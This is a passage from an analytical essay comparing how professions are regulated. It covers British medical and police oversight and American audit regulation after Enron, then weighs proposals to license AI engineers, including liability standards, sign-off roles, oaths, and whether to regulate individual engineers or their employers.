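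The results for patients are good, but the new GMC contributed little to the best of them. In 2004, Paul Aylin and colleagues calculated from hospital records that the death rate after open-heart surgery on children under one fell from 29 per cent in 1991–95 to 3 per cent in 1999–2002 at Bristol, and from 12 to 4 per cent in the rest of England. Doctors still dominated the GMC for nearly all of that time, so a new surgeon, outside attention to death rates and general progress in heart surgery are more likely explanations. Revalidation is hard to assess because it reached almost every doctor within a few years, leaving few unaffected doctors for comparison.

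Tougher regulation can also make doctors defensive. Hadiza Bawa-Garba, a trainee paediatrician, was working on an understaffed ward in Leicester in 2011 when a six-year-old patient, Jack Adcock, died of sepsis. A jury convicted her of manslaughter in 2015, and a tribunal suspended her for a year. The GMC thought this too lenient and persuaded the High Court to strike her off in January 2018, but the Court of Appeal restored the suspension that August. Many doctors said they would stop writing honest notes about their own mistakes. A government review recommended that the GMC lose its right to appeal against the tribunal and that the PSA keep its own. That seems a fair compromise, since letting the GMC appeal as well makes doctors more fearful and does little to protect patients.

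### American auditing after Enron

Until 2002, America's large audit firms reviewed one another's procedures every three years in a scheme run by the accountants' own association. A Public Oversight Board, which the association funded, supervised the reviews. In 2000, when the board wanted to examine whether auditors had improper financial ties to their clients, the association's members refused to pay for it.

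The energy company Enron collapsed in December 2001 after hiding much of its debt. The previous year, its auditor, Arthur Andersen, had earned $25 million for auditing Enron and $27 million for other work. A few weeks after the collapse, Deloitte gave Andersen a clean review.

Congress responded with the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002, which created the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB). The board registers audit firms, sets auditing standards, inspects audits and disciplines auditors, under the oversight of the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the federal markets regulator (SEC, 2026). Exactly two of its five members must be present or former certified accountants, and if one of them is the chair, that person must have been out of practice for at least five years. Listed companies and brokers fund the board. Congress therefore kept the profession from controlling the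 board's funding or a majority of its votes, while still allowing experienced auditors to work as inspectors.

The best evidence on how outside inspection affects audit quality comes from countries that blocked it. Many foreign firms audit companies listed in America, but China and several European countries long blocked inspections by the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB). In *Does PCAOB Inspection Access Improve Audit Quality?* (2016), Phillip Lamoreaux compared auditors the board could inspect with those it could not. Those open to inspection were more likely to warn that a client might not survive and to report weaknesses in its financial controls. Their clients also showed fewer signs of manipulating earnings. Countries that admit inspectors may differ in other ways, and a warning is useful only if it is justified. Still, all three measures suggest that auditors open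 to inspection do better work, and they come from the audits themselves rather than the board's opinion of its own work.

The board's inspection results are harder to interpret. It found serious shortcomings in 46 per cent of the audits it examined in 2023 and 39 per cent in 2024, but it deliberately picks risky audits, so these are not rates for the whole profession. In August 2026 it reported better results for the six largest firms (Cohn, 2026, *PCAOB inspection reports of largest audit firms show improvements*). Fewer criticisms may mean that audits improved or that inspectors became more lenient, and the published rate alone doesn't show which.

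Replacing self-regulation did not end the profession's influence. The Public Company Accounting Oversight Board needs experienced auditors, so it hires from firms that can later offer its staff better-paid jobs. Between 2015 and 2017, staff at KPMG, one of the big four firms, obtained confidential lists of audits the board planned to inspect, with help from people who had moved from the board to KPMG or hoped to. The SEC fined KPMG $50 million in 2019.

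Congress also kept some of the old secrecy. The board publishes an inspector's criticism of a firm's quality controls only if the firm fails to fix the problem within a year. Disciplinary cases stay confidential until they end. Kurt Hohl, the SEC's chief accountant, said in March 2026 that firms try to "slow roll" these cases so that nobody hears about them for years, according to the National Law Review's *Reading Between the Lines* (2026).

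Politics is now the board's larger problem. The Supreme Court ruled in 2010 that the SEC must be able to remove board members at will, and SEC chairs appointed by presidents of both parties have since removed most of its members. In 2025 the House voted to abolish the board and give its work to the SEC, but the provision failed in the Senate on procedural grounds. In January 2026 the SEC appointed four new members, including the chair, Demetrios Logothetis, who retired from EY in 2019 after forty years there. His career at a firm the board inspects is a reason for concern, but it also means he knows how audits go wrong.

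The SEC approved a 2026 budget of $362.1 million for the board, down 9.4 per cent from the year before, and cut the pay of the board's chair by 52 per cent, according to another SEC (2026) announcement. SEC chairman Paul Atkins said that the fee funding the board "functions as a tax" on companies and brokers. The SEC has also begun hiring for its own group to investigate auditors. According to the National Law Review, this may mean that the SEC will take over as the main enforcer, though the SEC has not said so. This would avoid the secrecy rule but weaken the board.

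PCAOB chair Logothetis plans to overhaul the board's inspections and a new standard on firms' quality controls (Cohn, 2026, *PCAOB chair plans to overhaul inspections*). The board had already delayed the standard. Mondaq's *PCAOB Requests Public Comment On Strategic Priorities In First Open Meeting* reports that he directed staff to ask the public which of the board's requirements are unnecessary. By 1 October 2026, the board had revised its agenda for new standards and rules after its first public comment period (Hagy, 2026, *PCAOB updates agenda after comment period*). Public consultation is better than private lobbying, but audit firms have the resources to answer every consultation, while ordinary shareholders seldom respond.

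### The Police Ombudsman for Northern Ireland

The police in Northern Ireland lost all control over how complaints against them were handled. During the Troubles, the conflict that lasted from the late 1960s to 1998, the Royal Ulster Constabulary investigated complaints against its own officers. A civilian commission could supervise the serious cases but had no investigators, and many Catholics trusted neither body. In 1997 Maurice Hayes, a former senior civil servant, recommended an independent office that would investigate complaints itself. That office, the Police Ombudsman, opened in November 2000.

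Every public complaint about an officer's conduct goes to the Ombudsman, whose investigators have police powers in such cases. They can also investigate without a complaint. The Ombudsman sends evidence of a crime to the public prosecutor and recommends discipline to the police, and can require a disciplinary hearing if the chief constable refuses to hold one. Outsiders therefore run the investigation, but a court or the police force decides whether an officer is guilty and what the penalty should be.

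The first Ombudsman, Nuala O'Loan, was a lawyer who had never been a police officer, but her office recruited experienced detectives from police forces elsewhere. This addressed the old objection that only police can judge police, because her investigators knew the work but had no obligations to the officers they questioned.

In 2001 O'Loan reported on the Omagh bombing, which had killed 29 people three years earlier. She found that the force had not acted properly on intelligence it received before the attack, and she criticised the leadership of the chief constable, Ronnie Flanagan, who angrily rejected her findings. In 2007 she reported that officers handling informers had protected members of a loyalist gang linked to ten murders. A police force is very unlikely to publish such findings about itself.

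The Ombudsman has clearly succeeded in scrutinising the police. It is less certain that the office made officers behave better, because a peace agreement, a new police service and the recruitment of many more Catholics all came within a few years of its opening and could also explain any improvement.

The office of the Police Ombudsman for Northern Ireland has not always been equally independent. In 2011 government inspectors found that it had rewritten some reports on killings from the Troubles to soften criticism of the police, without a proper explanation. O'Loan's successor as Ombudsman, Al Hutchinson, left before his term ended. The Ombudsman serves a single seven-year term and so does not need to please anyone to be reappointed, but this evidently does not protect the office's staff from pressure or stop them from being too cautious.

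Delay is the other persistent problem. In addition to its current cases, the Ombudsman's office took on hundreds of complaints about events decades old, and budget cuts in 2014 reduced the team that dealt with them. Some families have waited more than ten years for a report. Retired officers have also challenged the office's findings, and in 2020 Northern Ireland's Court of Appeal ruled that an Ombudsman's public report may not declare officers guilty of crimes or misconduct. This limit is reasonable because those officers had no trial at which to defend themselves.

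### The College of Policing and professionalism from above

In England and Wales, the government decided that the police should become a profession and set up most of the necessary institutions itself. The College of Policing, which opened in 2012, is the professional body for everyone who works in policing. It sets standards and training but is an arm's-length body of the Home Office, the interior ministry. Evetts would call this professionalism from above. In a review by the College of Policing (2022), the minister who had established the College admitted that it had an uncertain start.

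The College published a code of ethics in 2014 that told officers to challenge and report colleagues' improper conduct, a duty missing from the American chiefs' pledge of 1957. A shorter code replaced it in 2024, along with a separate statutory code that requires chief constables to promote ethical behaviour in their forces. Police Chief Magazine's *The Professionalization of Policing in the U.K* considers whether a police code could also help officers resist unreasonable government policy. Officers may well need such a code, but it would carry more weight if the body that wrote it did not depend on the government.

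The College also keeps the barred list. Since 2017 no police force in England or Wales may hire anyone on it, and forces must report the officers, staff and volunteers they dismiss for misconduct or incompetence. The list is simpler and stricter than the American index of decertified officers. Its weakness is that officers are added only after a disciplinary panel has found against them.

From 2016, independent lawyers chaired police misconduct hearings in serious cases, a change meant to make the hearings fairer and more open. Chief constables, especially in London, complained that these outsiders were more lenient than they would have been and were keeping on officers they wanted to dismiss. A chief trying to repair a force's reputation has reasons to want a dismissal that a lawyer thinking about fairness to the accused does not share. In 2024 the government gave the chair back to chief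 officers and kept the lawyers as advisers.

### A licence for police officers

In January 2026 a Home Office white paper, a statement of government plans, proposed a "Licence to Practise" for police officers. It describes the licence mostly as support, through regular checks on wellbeing and development, clear career paths and a record of training. The accompanying announcement, *White paper sets out reforms to policing*, sounds much stricter. Officers would have to renew the licence throughout their careers, and those who still fell short after further attempts would be removed from the profession.

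The government has not decided who would issue the licence or how officers would renew it, according to a ministerial answer in Parallel Parliament's *Police*. The white paper does not say who could take it away. In July 2026, a commission on police leadership suggested that a planned National Police Service should keep the database behind the licence, according to the College of Policing's *List of recommendations*. The database would hold a "digital passport" recording each officer's training, appraisals and conduct.

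The National Police Service would also absorb the College, the chief constables' council and the National Crime Agency, and its head would answer directly to the Home Secretary, the minister in charge of policing. If it ran the licence too, one organisation would employ officers, write their professional standards and hold the records used to decide whether they could work. Ten years earlier, the College had wanted a licence to help it become independent of the Home Office. Alex Marshall, then its chief executive, told MPs in 2016 that this independence was the College's overall aim and that the lack of any licence was one obstacle, according to Police Professional's *College to push for increased autonomy*.

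The College of Policing welcomed the 2026 plan. In *Our response to government's police reform proposals* (2026), its chief executive, Andy Marsh, called the licence an officer's "professional shield". A record of proper training could protect an officer who did as he had been taught. But such a record, like the customary care standard in medicine, could also make the training itself harder to criticise.

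Police officers largely oppose the government's proposed licence to practise. They cannot join a trade union, and most belong to the Police Federation, a staff association. Kent Police Federation's *Questions Over Government's Proposed Policing Licence to Practise* (2026) reported that 80 per cent of the Federation's members opposed the licence, though the Federation is itself campaigning against it. The Federation argues that forces routinely cancel training to fill gaps elsewhere, according to the House of Lords Library, and its London branch expects the licence to be a "tick-box exercise". In North Yorkshire Police Federation's *Policing White Paper* (2026), branch chair Rob Bowles asked how a licence would fit with the checks on fitness and competence that officers already undergo.

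Police Professional's *CoP backs licence to practise recommendation in leadership report* notes that more than a fifth of new sergeants and inspectors in the commission's survey had received no formal leadership training after more than two years in the job. Officers should not lose their livelihood because their force never gave them this training. If a licence to practise is introduced, a force should have to prove that it offered the training before anyone can hold the lack of it against an officer.

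The Ministry of Justice has been consulting on a different model, in which an independent regulator set up by law would regulate probation officers, who supervise offenders in the community. The Prison Reform Trust (2026), a charity, took no position on registering them, but said in October that a regulator must be free of undue influence from the ministry and its prison and probation service. It also warned against blaming individual staff for the organisation's failings. Both points apply to the police licence, for which the government has not yet promised an independent regulator.

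### Fewer local overseers and a review of misconduct cases

The government plans to license police officers and also to abolish the police and crime commissioners, who hold chief constables to account. Voters in most of England and Wales have elected these commissioners since 2012. Each sets a force's priorities and can dismiss its chief. The posts will end in 2028. Emily Spurrell, who chairs the commissioners' association, wrote in *It's time for policing to modernise* that deputy mayors would take over in some areas, and boards of part-time councillors in most of England. The arrangement for Wales was still undecided.

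Spurrell supports much of the white paper but thinks the boards would be as invisible to the public as the authorities that commissioners replaced. In The Independent's *Mahmood to present radical policing reforms to MPs*, she called the concentration of power in the Home Secretary and the head of the new national force "constitutionally alien". Her concern about local scrutiny is reasonable, although she is also defending her members' jobs. The Institute for Government, a think tank, also notes that the national service would set the direction of policing, whereas the chief constables' council can only coordinate.

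The same reforms would strengthen some outside controls. The police inspectorate can currently only recommend changes, and forces sometimes ignore it. Under the Home Office plan, it could order a failing force to act if the Home Secretary agreed. The Home Secretary could also remove chief constables for persistent failure, a power ministers gave up in a similar form in 2011. A minister who can dismiss a chief for poor results may be tempted to do so over an unpopular decision about a protest, so the promised safeguards for chiefs' operational independence will be important.

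In July 2026 the government launched a review of the police misconduct system, led by Lynne Owens, a former deputy head of London's police, and the barrister Jason Beer. The Home Office's *Police misconduct processes to be reviewed* gives delay as the main reason: victims' families can wait years for an answer, and innocent officers can spend years away from normal duties. In one case, a London officer shot Jermaine Baker dead in December 2015 during an operation to stop a prisoner's escape. A disciplinary panel cleared the officer only in 2025, after a dispute about the legal test that went to the Supreme Court.

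The white paper had promised that such a review would also ask whether the threshold for investigating misconduct was too low. The Independent Office for Police Conduct, the watchdog for serious cases, supports that and thinks the present system falls too heavily on front-line officers (IOPC, 2026). The government is also changing the test for force in misconduct cases. At present, an officer's mistaken belief that he was in danger must be both honest and reasonable. Under the new test, an honest belief would be enough, even if it was unreasonable. This will spare some officers a long ordeal, but it narrows what an outside investigator can criticise. Faster investigations would help both families and officers, while a higher threshold would help officers but disadvantage some complainants.

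None of this is settled. The Association of Police and Crime Commissioners' *APCC Chair comment on the government's plan to legislate to reform policing* records that the government promised a Police Reform Bill in May, and Andy Burnham became prime minister over the summer. Another bill still in progress, listed in Ghazi's (2026) *What is Before Parliament?*, could matter more to investigators than the licence. It would impose a *duty of candour* on public authorities and officials, requiring them to be open with inquiries, inquests and official investigations. Campaigners want it because the authorities tried to shift the blame for the 1989 Hillsborough football disaster, in which 97 people died.

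### Which designs have worked

Outside regulators can draw on professional expertise. O'Loan's office hired detectives from other forces, the PCAOB hires auditors, and British medical tribunals include at least one doctor. In each case the experts supply knowledge without having final authority as representatives of their profession. This works better than appointing a few lay people and hoping they will stand up to the professionals. It also answers the complaint that outside regulators are amateurs more fully than Florida's law does.

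The Northern Ireland Ombudsman and the PCAOB are the strongest examples of restored scrutiny, because both can collect evidence without the profession's permission. The PSA has less power, but its right to challenge lenient penalties fills a gap at little cost. British doctors kept a large role in their own regulation, and it would be hard to argue that the GMC now lacks medical expertise. The English police licence, as it stands, might raise training standards but adds no outside scrutiny.

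Police departments that discipline their own officers can take years to do so, which weakens delay as an objection to outside regulators. Much of the delay comes from passing a case between investigators, prosecutors, courts and disciplinary panels, and a better timetable could reduce it. Defensiveness among professionals is harder to avoid. If doctors expect honest notes to end their careers, even an independent regulator learns less.

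When the state takes over regulation from a profession, the most distinctive risk is political interference. American auditors lost control of their regulator, and each new SEC chair can now remake it. The regulator would be better protected if its members served a single fixed term and no minister or commission could cut its budget at will, though an official with a secure post can still fail to act independently, as Hutchinson did in Northern Ireland.

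## Licensing and codes for AI engineers

A dentist needs a licence to read a patient's X-ray, but the engineers who build an AI system to read it do not. Some lawyers and professional bodies want AI engineers to be licensed too. Most objections to their plans are older than modern AI, because American engineers and computer scientists had already spent about twenty years arguing over whether to license people who write software.

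### The licence that few programmers wanted

In June 1998, Texas became the first state to license software engineers as *professional engineers* (PEs), a status that civil and mechanical engineers already had. A PE may offer engineering services directly to the public and approve designs for roads or buildings that a state agency has to check. Supporters expected the licence to improve both software and the teaching of software development, according to *A Rice University Perspective on Software Engineering Licensing*, by two professors who were sceptical from the outset.

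The Texas licensing board asked the ACM and the IEEE Computer Society to help it decide what the exams should test. The two societies were already working together on a curriculum and a code of ethics. The ACM accepted the code but opposed licensing. In May 1999 its council called licensing premature and said it would not solve the problems of software quality. In June 2000 the ACM withdrew from its joint committee with the IEEE Computer Society, which it thought had become too closely tied to licensing.

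ACM (2002) gave two main reasons against licensing software engineers. Candidates for the Professional Engineer (PE) licence had to pass tests in subjects such as fluid mechanics and thermodynamics, which would take time from more relevant study. The public would also take a licence as an assurance that its holder could produce reliable software, and ACM's council thought the field's knowledge was too limited to support that assurance. ACM added that an occupation can be a profession without licensing.

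John Knight and Nancy Leveson chaired an ACM task force on software that affects public safety, where the case for licensing is easiest to make. In *Should Software Engineers Be Licensed?* (2002), they reported its unanimous conclusion that a Professional Engineer licence would be neither practical nor effective. Some of their reasons concerned the exam. It had become entirely multiple choice after candidates brought legal challenges over subjectively marked questions, and updating it typically took three years.

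Other reasons would apply to almost any licence. Nearly all states exempted engineers who worked for companies, and companies wrote virtually all safety-critical software, so the law would have missed the people it most needed to reach. The task force also couldn't tell where in a team the requirement should stop, since it might cover testers, project managers or even someone who uses a spreadsheet. Because employers needed far more programmers than they could find, they would accept only an exam that most candidates could pass.

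Knight and Leveson also worried about the courts. American judges had rejected malpractice claims against software engineers because software engineering was not a licensed profession. Licensing might have removed that obstacle and allowed juries and insurers to decide what counted as good engineering, which an injured patient might see as an advantage. Members of the profession therefore opposed licensing partly because it would expose them to outside judgment, although critics of professions usually expect a licence to keep outsiders away.

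Parnas (2002), in *Licensing Software Engineers in Canada*, supported licensing. He thought the usual reasons for it applied to software as much as to any other professional work, because software had replaced mechanical and electronic parts in aircraft and medical devices. Every Canadian province and territory now restricts the title "software engineer". But each regulates the work differently, and regulators have had trouble distinguishing it from ordinary software development, according to NiFhaolain, Hines and Nallur (2023), in *Statutory Professions in AI governance and their consequences for explainable AI*.

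In Texas the licence changed very little. People with at least 12 years' experience could get it without sitting the exams, yet only 44 software engineers held one in May 2002. The Rice professors wrote that no student had asked them about it in four years. Its only visible effect at Rice was that they renamed a course from "software engineering" to "software construction".

Texas closed the experience-only route to a software engineering license in 2006, so until 2013 applicants had to take an exam in another branch of engineering. *NCEES Ends Software Engineering PE Exam* (NSPE, 2018) describes how the National Society of Professional Engineers, the Texas board and two IEEE bodies developed a dedicated exam. NCEES, the national council that runs engineering exams, had offered it five times to 81 candidates by early 2018, and decided to drop it after a last sitting in April 2019. In April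 2017, the exam had 15 first-time takers, compared with 317 for chemical engineering.

IEEE-USA blames the general engineering exam that candidates had to pass first, because many competent software engineers were unprepared for it. Tim Miller, an NCEES official, told NSPE that it is hard to get people to take an exam if state boards aren't regulating the profession. Both explanations are probably right, but Miller's matters more for AI. Programmers might have studied general engineering subjects such as thermodynamics if they had needed the licence to keep working.

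There were too few licensed programmers to tell whether they would have written safer software, but the episode shows that a licence has little effect when people can do the same work without one. Programmers were also already scarce, so they had little to gain from keeping rivals out. This is a corrective to the theory of social closure, which might suggest that they would welcome any restriction on entry.

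### Sharma's plan

Sharma proposes a licence that would be much harder to ignore. In *AI's Hippocratic Oath* (2025), she starts from the claim that irresponsible engineering causes harmful AI. Early in the Covid pandemic, developers produced hundreds of tools to diagnose patients and predict how ill they would become, including some that they built and deployed within four weeks. One review she cites examined 62 models and found none fit for clinical use, partly because researchers had made basic errors in training and testing them. She thinks engineers would have been more careful if they could have lost their right to practise for such errors.

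Her plan would first make safety, security and ethics compulsory for university students of AI. Many universities teach AI, but very few of their degrees require these subjects. Graduates would then need a federal licence to build AI products commercially. She would exempt research and open-source work, just as a scientist who studies a new treatment in a laboratory is not practising medicine.

A licensing board would decide what else counts as AI engineering, such as whether people who compile training data or test models need a licence. The board and professional associations would also write standards for technical and ethical decisions, in far more detail than existing codes. Sharma's example is the psychiatrists' diagnostic manual. Thousands of experts took six years to prepare it, and they revise it using public comments.

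Colleagues or members of the public could report an engineer to a disciplinary tribunal, which could fine him, restrict his work or revoke his licence. Drawing on the Hyatt Regency case, Sharma wants whoever gives a product final approval to answer for all of it, from the choice of data to the *red-teaming*, in which testers try to make the system misbehave.

People harmed by the product could sue the engineer for malpractice even without a contract with him. The court would apply the customary care standard, so it would not hold him liable for following a minority view that responsible experts supported. Sharma presents this as a benefit for careful engineers, who could otherwise face juries that distrust the whole industry.

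She also hopes to shift power from employers to engineers. If the profession prohibited open release of highly capable models, for example, Meta could not make its engineers release one. Employers would probably pay for malpractice insurance, which would give them a reason not to demand risky work. Engineers could discuss dangers with colleagues at other companies, and a licence would make it easier to leave and start a rival firm.

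Sharma told an interviewer at Fordham University, where she teaches, that her goal was "provocation", but the proposal is specific enough to compare with what happened in other professions.

### How she would stop engineers from protecting themselves

Sharma accepts that a new profession might lower its standards, fail to enforce them or keep out competent people. Her warnings come mostly from medicine. American doctors sought protection from lawsuits by inviting state legislatures to write practice guidelines into law, where patients could not challenge them as inadequate. Legislatures also capped damages. Sharma wants the federal government to refuse to write such standards for AI engineers and to stop insurers from pressing engineers to cut corners.

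Many medical boards enforce their standards weakly because they lack staff and money. Sharma would fund the AI board properly and open its disciplinary process to the public. She would also appoint lay members with a particular interest in enforcement, and let a separate agency such as the FTC enforce the standards. To prevent unfair barriers to entry, she would reserve half the board's seats for people who are not practising AI engineers and rely on the antitrust law that the FTC used against North Carolina's dentists.

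Experience in other professions suggests that FTC enforcement would make the most difference. Lay members of American licensing boards often miss meetings or defer to the experts, whereas the federal audit regulator can inspect firms without the profession's permission. But if outsiders held half the seats and a federal agency enforced the rules, the plan would be much less like self-regulation, because engineers would supply the knowledge but share the decisions with them.

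That might well be a better plan, but it fits badly with Sharma's reasons for preferring professionalisation to ordinary regulation. She argues that government lacks expertise, can't match the industry's pay and is vulnerable to company lobbying. An FTC with those weaknesses would be a poor judge of AI engineers. If it could hire enough experts to judge engineers, it could probably regulate their employers too.

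Open disciplinary proceedings have fewer drawbacks. They would let customers learn about bad engineers and let journalists check whether the board was treating colleagues too gently.

### Whether courts should defer to AI engineers

In *AI Malpractice*, the legal scholar Bryan Choi (2024) is more cautious about customary care and recommends *strict liability* for now, meaning that developers would pay for the harm their systems cause even if they had been careful. Later, courts would apply the professional standard to work that requires discretion and on which experts cannot agree. Where experts can agree on basic standards, juries would apply the ordinary test of reasonable care.

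Choi would defer to experts only where they disagree, because he thinks a reasonableness test works badly when a community has no shared norms for a jury to apply. He notes in Lawfare that despite long efforts to define reasonable software development, rival factions remain and there is little evidence that any one approach is clearly safer.

The choice of standard also affects who has influence inside the industry. According to a Jotwell review of Choi's article, the professional standard would give AI ethics principles new legal weight and so help people who are pushing for better practices. Under the ordinary standard of reasonable care, AI developers might face much greater liability.

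Choi doubts whether the field has enough agreed standards. Sharma replies that a lack of agreed standards is a reason to professionalise the field, because licensing would force engineers to settle them. Licensing might do this, but courts could start deferring to accepted practice before anyone knew whether that practice was good.

Suppose five companies build all the most capable models, and each tests a new model for two weeks. A fault that a third week would have revealed then injures someone. To win under a customary-care standard, the injured person needs an expert to testify that two weeks fell short of accepted practice. But two weeks is the accepted practice, and most of the experts work for those five companies. The tug owners without radios could not rely on common practice in this way.

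Choi's sequence is better for the public. While strict liability applied, companies would have to pay for the harm their systems caused, which would give them a reason to learn which precautions worked. Courts could become more deferential once the field had learned this. But a careful small developer might have to pay for an accident that nobody could have prevented.

### Registers, signatures and oaths

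Other proposals would license fewer people or require less of them. In a position statement, NSPE says that people who design, develop, deploy or oversee AI systems with a direct impact on public safety should meet the standards of professional engineering licensure. NSPE's members already hold such licences, so the policy would also extend their jurisdiction into AI. NSPE does not say in the statement which exam these people would take now that the software exam has been discontinued.

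Britain's chartered institute for IT, the BCS, wants a public register of people who work with AI or in other high-stakes technology roles. It would assess applicants' competence and ethical values and remove those who broke its code, according to ITPro's *'Unethical' tech leaders should be struck off like negligent doctors*. This is stricter than ordinary registration, but it would be licensing only if the law barred unregistered people from the work.

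The BCS campaigned for the register during the inquiry into the Post Office scandal, in which courts had wrongly convicted hundreds of people who ran post offices after faulty accounting software showed money missing. It promised to discipline any members whom the investigations found at fault. It had also surveyed 1,304 IT professionals in 2023. Tech Monitor reports that 19 per cent had faced an ethical problem with a high-stakes system in the past year, and that 41 per cent of those had received no support from their organisation. Some said their employer had threatened them with discipline or dismissal.

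These answers support the BCS's call for safe ways to report wrongdoing at least as much as its call for a register. An IT manager whose boss threatens to sack him for raising a concern needs a safe way to report it, and being on a register won't help him much. The BCS seems to recognise this, because it also wants to hold chief executives to account.

In the Law Gazette, the barrister Jacob Turner and the policy specialist Tristan Goodman propose regulating anyone who "develops AI systems in the course of business", whatever their job title or degree. They borrow the idea from British finance, where regulators look at what people do because job titles keep changing. Such a rule would be hard to evade, but it would cover everyone from the designer of a medical system to a programmer who adds a chatbot to a shop's website.

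NiFhaolain and colleagues propose a narrower solution, a legally protected "AI Architect" who would have to sign off certain systems during development and after any substantial change. Her duties to the public would take precedence over those to her employer, and the law would protect her from dismissal for carrying out her public duties. Most of her colleagues would not need a licence. Similarly, where American states already require licensed approval of an engineering design, only the person who authorises it needs to be a Professional Engineer.

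An oath would be the easiest measure to adopt. Turner and Goodman invoke the Hippocratic oath, and Sharma (2023), in *Setting a Higher Bar*, describes "do no harm" as an ideal for engineers rather than a promise about results. The ideal would be hard to apply as a rule. Any tool that looks for cancer will miss some tumours, so an engineer who accepted no harm could never release one. Doctors have detailed standards for deciding which risks are acceptable.

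An oath for AI engineers without standards or penalties would resemble the American police chiefs' pledge of 1957. The ACM code made no significant difference to developers' answers in an experiment, which is another reason not to expect much from such an oath.

### How well the medical model fits the work

Unlike a surgeon's patients, companies that employ AI engineers can usually judge the engineers' competence. A large AI company can probably do so better than any board whose exam most applicants must be able to pass. The Rice professors wrote of software in 2002 that corporations can tell professionals from charlatans.

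The argument from incompetence is stronger for small firms, where a licence would probably do most to raise standards. A hospital that buys a diagnostic tool from a new company may not know whether anyone at the company understands medical statistics. Requiring a qualified person to approve the tool could prevent the kind of basic errors that ruined the Covid models, much as even modest requirements seem to have made midwives safer.

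At the largest companies, the more likely problem is that competent people are working on something that could harm outsiders. A licence would help only if it changed engineers' duties to the public and let them act on those duties. Sharma thinks it would, because engineers could cite professional standards when they refused an order, and a company that overruled them would risk being sued.

But the employer could look for another licensed engineer willing to approve the product. Suppose only 10 per cent of licensed engineers would approve it. If the employer can ask 20 of them and each decides independently, the chance that at least one will agree is 1 − 0.9²⁰, or about 88 per cent. A clear ban would change this, because anyone who approved the product would risk losing their licence. On a question such as how much testing is enough, however, customary care could protect engineers who approve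 the product as well as those who refuse. The tolerance Sharma offers engineers for different schools of thought therefore weakens their power to refuse.

Large teams cause a different problem. Making one person answer for a whole product gives her a good reason to ask what everyone else has checked. An engineer could have calculated the load on the Hyatt Regency's connections, but no comparable calculation can show that a general-purpose AI system will behave safely with millions of users. If the person responsible for such a system signs anyway, either her signature becomes a formality or she takes the blame for something nobody could have verified.

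The ACM objected in 2002 that a licence would promise more than the field could deliver. Sharma replies that professional standards begin as crude minimums and improve with experience, and that engineers already have methods for testing data for bias and for trying to break a system. That is a fair answer for a narrow tool with a known use. For the newest general-purpose systems, a board could at least require engineers to record what they did and did not test. She points out that such records would help an injured person find out what went wrong, which would make outside scrutiny easier.

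A national licence also has to account for work that can move abroad. Surgeons have to be where their patients are, but a company can train a model in one country and sell it in another. Opponents of the Texas licence warned that companies would leave the state. There seems to be no evidence that any did, but so few people needed the licence that it was a poor test of that warning.

The law could require a licensed engineer to approve any AI product sold in the country, wherever the company built it. American law treats foreign auditors of listed companies in a similar way. An approval requirement would not stop people from downloading a free model from abroad, as readers of *Licensing AI Engineers*, by the security expert Bruce Schneier (2024), pointed out. Schneier saw the appeal of licensing AI engineers but was not sure it was feasible.

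### Whether engineers or their employers would gain autonomy

Professionalism gave American police departments far more independence than it gave their officers. Something similar could happen in AI, because companies decide how many engineers to hire, how long those engineers can spend on testing and whether to release the product. Larson found that engineers never became as powerful as doctors partly because large employers did not want to share control.

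The profession might also depend on a few companies. Sharma notes that in 2011 about half as many people with new AI doctorates went into industry as into academia, and that by 2021 more than twice as many did. The people with enough experience to sit on a licensing board, write its standards or testify about accepted practice would therefore often be current or former employees of the firms whose work was in question. Several members of a board could even have the same employer, unlike North Carolina's dentists, who ran separate practices.

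AI engineers have some advantages that police officers lack. Companies compete hard to hire them, they do not work in a quasi-military hierarchy, and those with rare skills can threaten to leave. The BART engineers also had useful skills, but their employer still dismissed them. Sharma admits that AI engineers, despite their bargaining power, depend on the few companies that can afford to build advanced systems.

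Her plan would help most if it included the protection from dismissal that NiFhaolain and colleagues propose. An engineer could then win her job back in court, which neither a code nor an oath enabled the BART engineers to do. Without that protection, the company would probably gain more from the licence than the engineer would. It could show regulators her signature as proof that a qualified professional had approved the system, and then blame her if the system failed.

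### What a licence certifies when models write the code

AI models can now write software, so an engineer may spend more time checking a model's code than writing her own. An exam in writing code would be a poor test for someone who mostly supervises a model. Licensing can still serve a purpose, because a licensed professional engineer's approval has always covered drawings by other people. But that engineer can usually question the people who made them, and knows roughly what mistakes to expect. A reviewer of machine-written code may have far more to read and less idea of where it is likely to be wrong.

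In *Institutions for the Post-Scarcity of Judgment*, Lovén (2026) considers this problem for professions in general. When a model has drafted a diagnosis or a contract, he argues, licensing bodies cannot say what the professional's credential still guarantees. He suggests narrower credentials for particular ways of using AI, or credentials that make the holder strictly liable for any AI-produced work she signs. Another option is to certify the workflow instead of the person.

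For AI engineering, strict liability for the engineer who signs off seems too harsh unless her employer pays the damages. She can't read everything the model produces, and the company gains most from the speed. Certifying the company's workflow is more promising. An outsider could check which changes a human reviewed, what tests the code had to pass and who could stop a release, without assuming that one engineer understood every line.

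Lovén also warns that if the law still requires a licensed person's approval while AI makes the work almost free, fees will depend on how many people hold a licence. Licence holders would then have a stronger reason to keep entry difficult, despite doing less of the work. Programmers had little use for social closure in 1998 because employers needed so many of them. If models reduce that demand, a licence could look much more attractive to those who already have jobs.

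### Regulating engineers or regulating companies

Many critics think that licensing engineers targets the wrong people, because boards and executives decide what to build and when to sell it. Sharma answers in *Setting a Higher Bar* that directors and executives lack the technical knowledge to tell whether their plans are feasible or wise. A hospital's board sets the budget, but it can't make cuts that would force doctors to commit malpractice.

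The hospital is a helpful comparison, but it does not show that licensing individuals is enough, because governments license doctors and also regulate hospitals and the drugs they use. A doctor can refuse to perform an unsafe operation but cannot make the hospital buy a scanner. An AI engineer could likewise refuse to approve a system, but could not give the safety team more computers or stop the directors from entering a race with a rival.

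Sharma also replies that rules for companies can favour the largest ones. Big firms can afford to comply and small ones often can't, so licensing companies might protect the leaders from competition. An engineer with her own licence could take it to a new firm. That is an advantage, but to compete with the leaders a start-up would also need an enormous amount of computing power, which her licence would not help it buy.

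Turner and Goodman would use professional rules alongside rules for companies and for the technology itself. In finance, Britain regulates certain individuals as well as the firms that employ them, and people who suffer losses can still sue. Combining the rules avoids most of the objection, since an engineer's duty to speak up is more useful when an outside regulator can investigate what she reports.

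Sharma still sees an important job for regulation, but says it "works best when cast in a supporting role", and she expects professionalisation to take years. Legislators who accepted both points could create a licensing board, tell voters that they had dealt with AI safety, and put off rules for the companies until the board had time to work.

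## Professional standards for AI safety researchers and auditors

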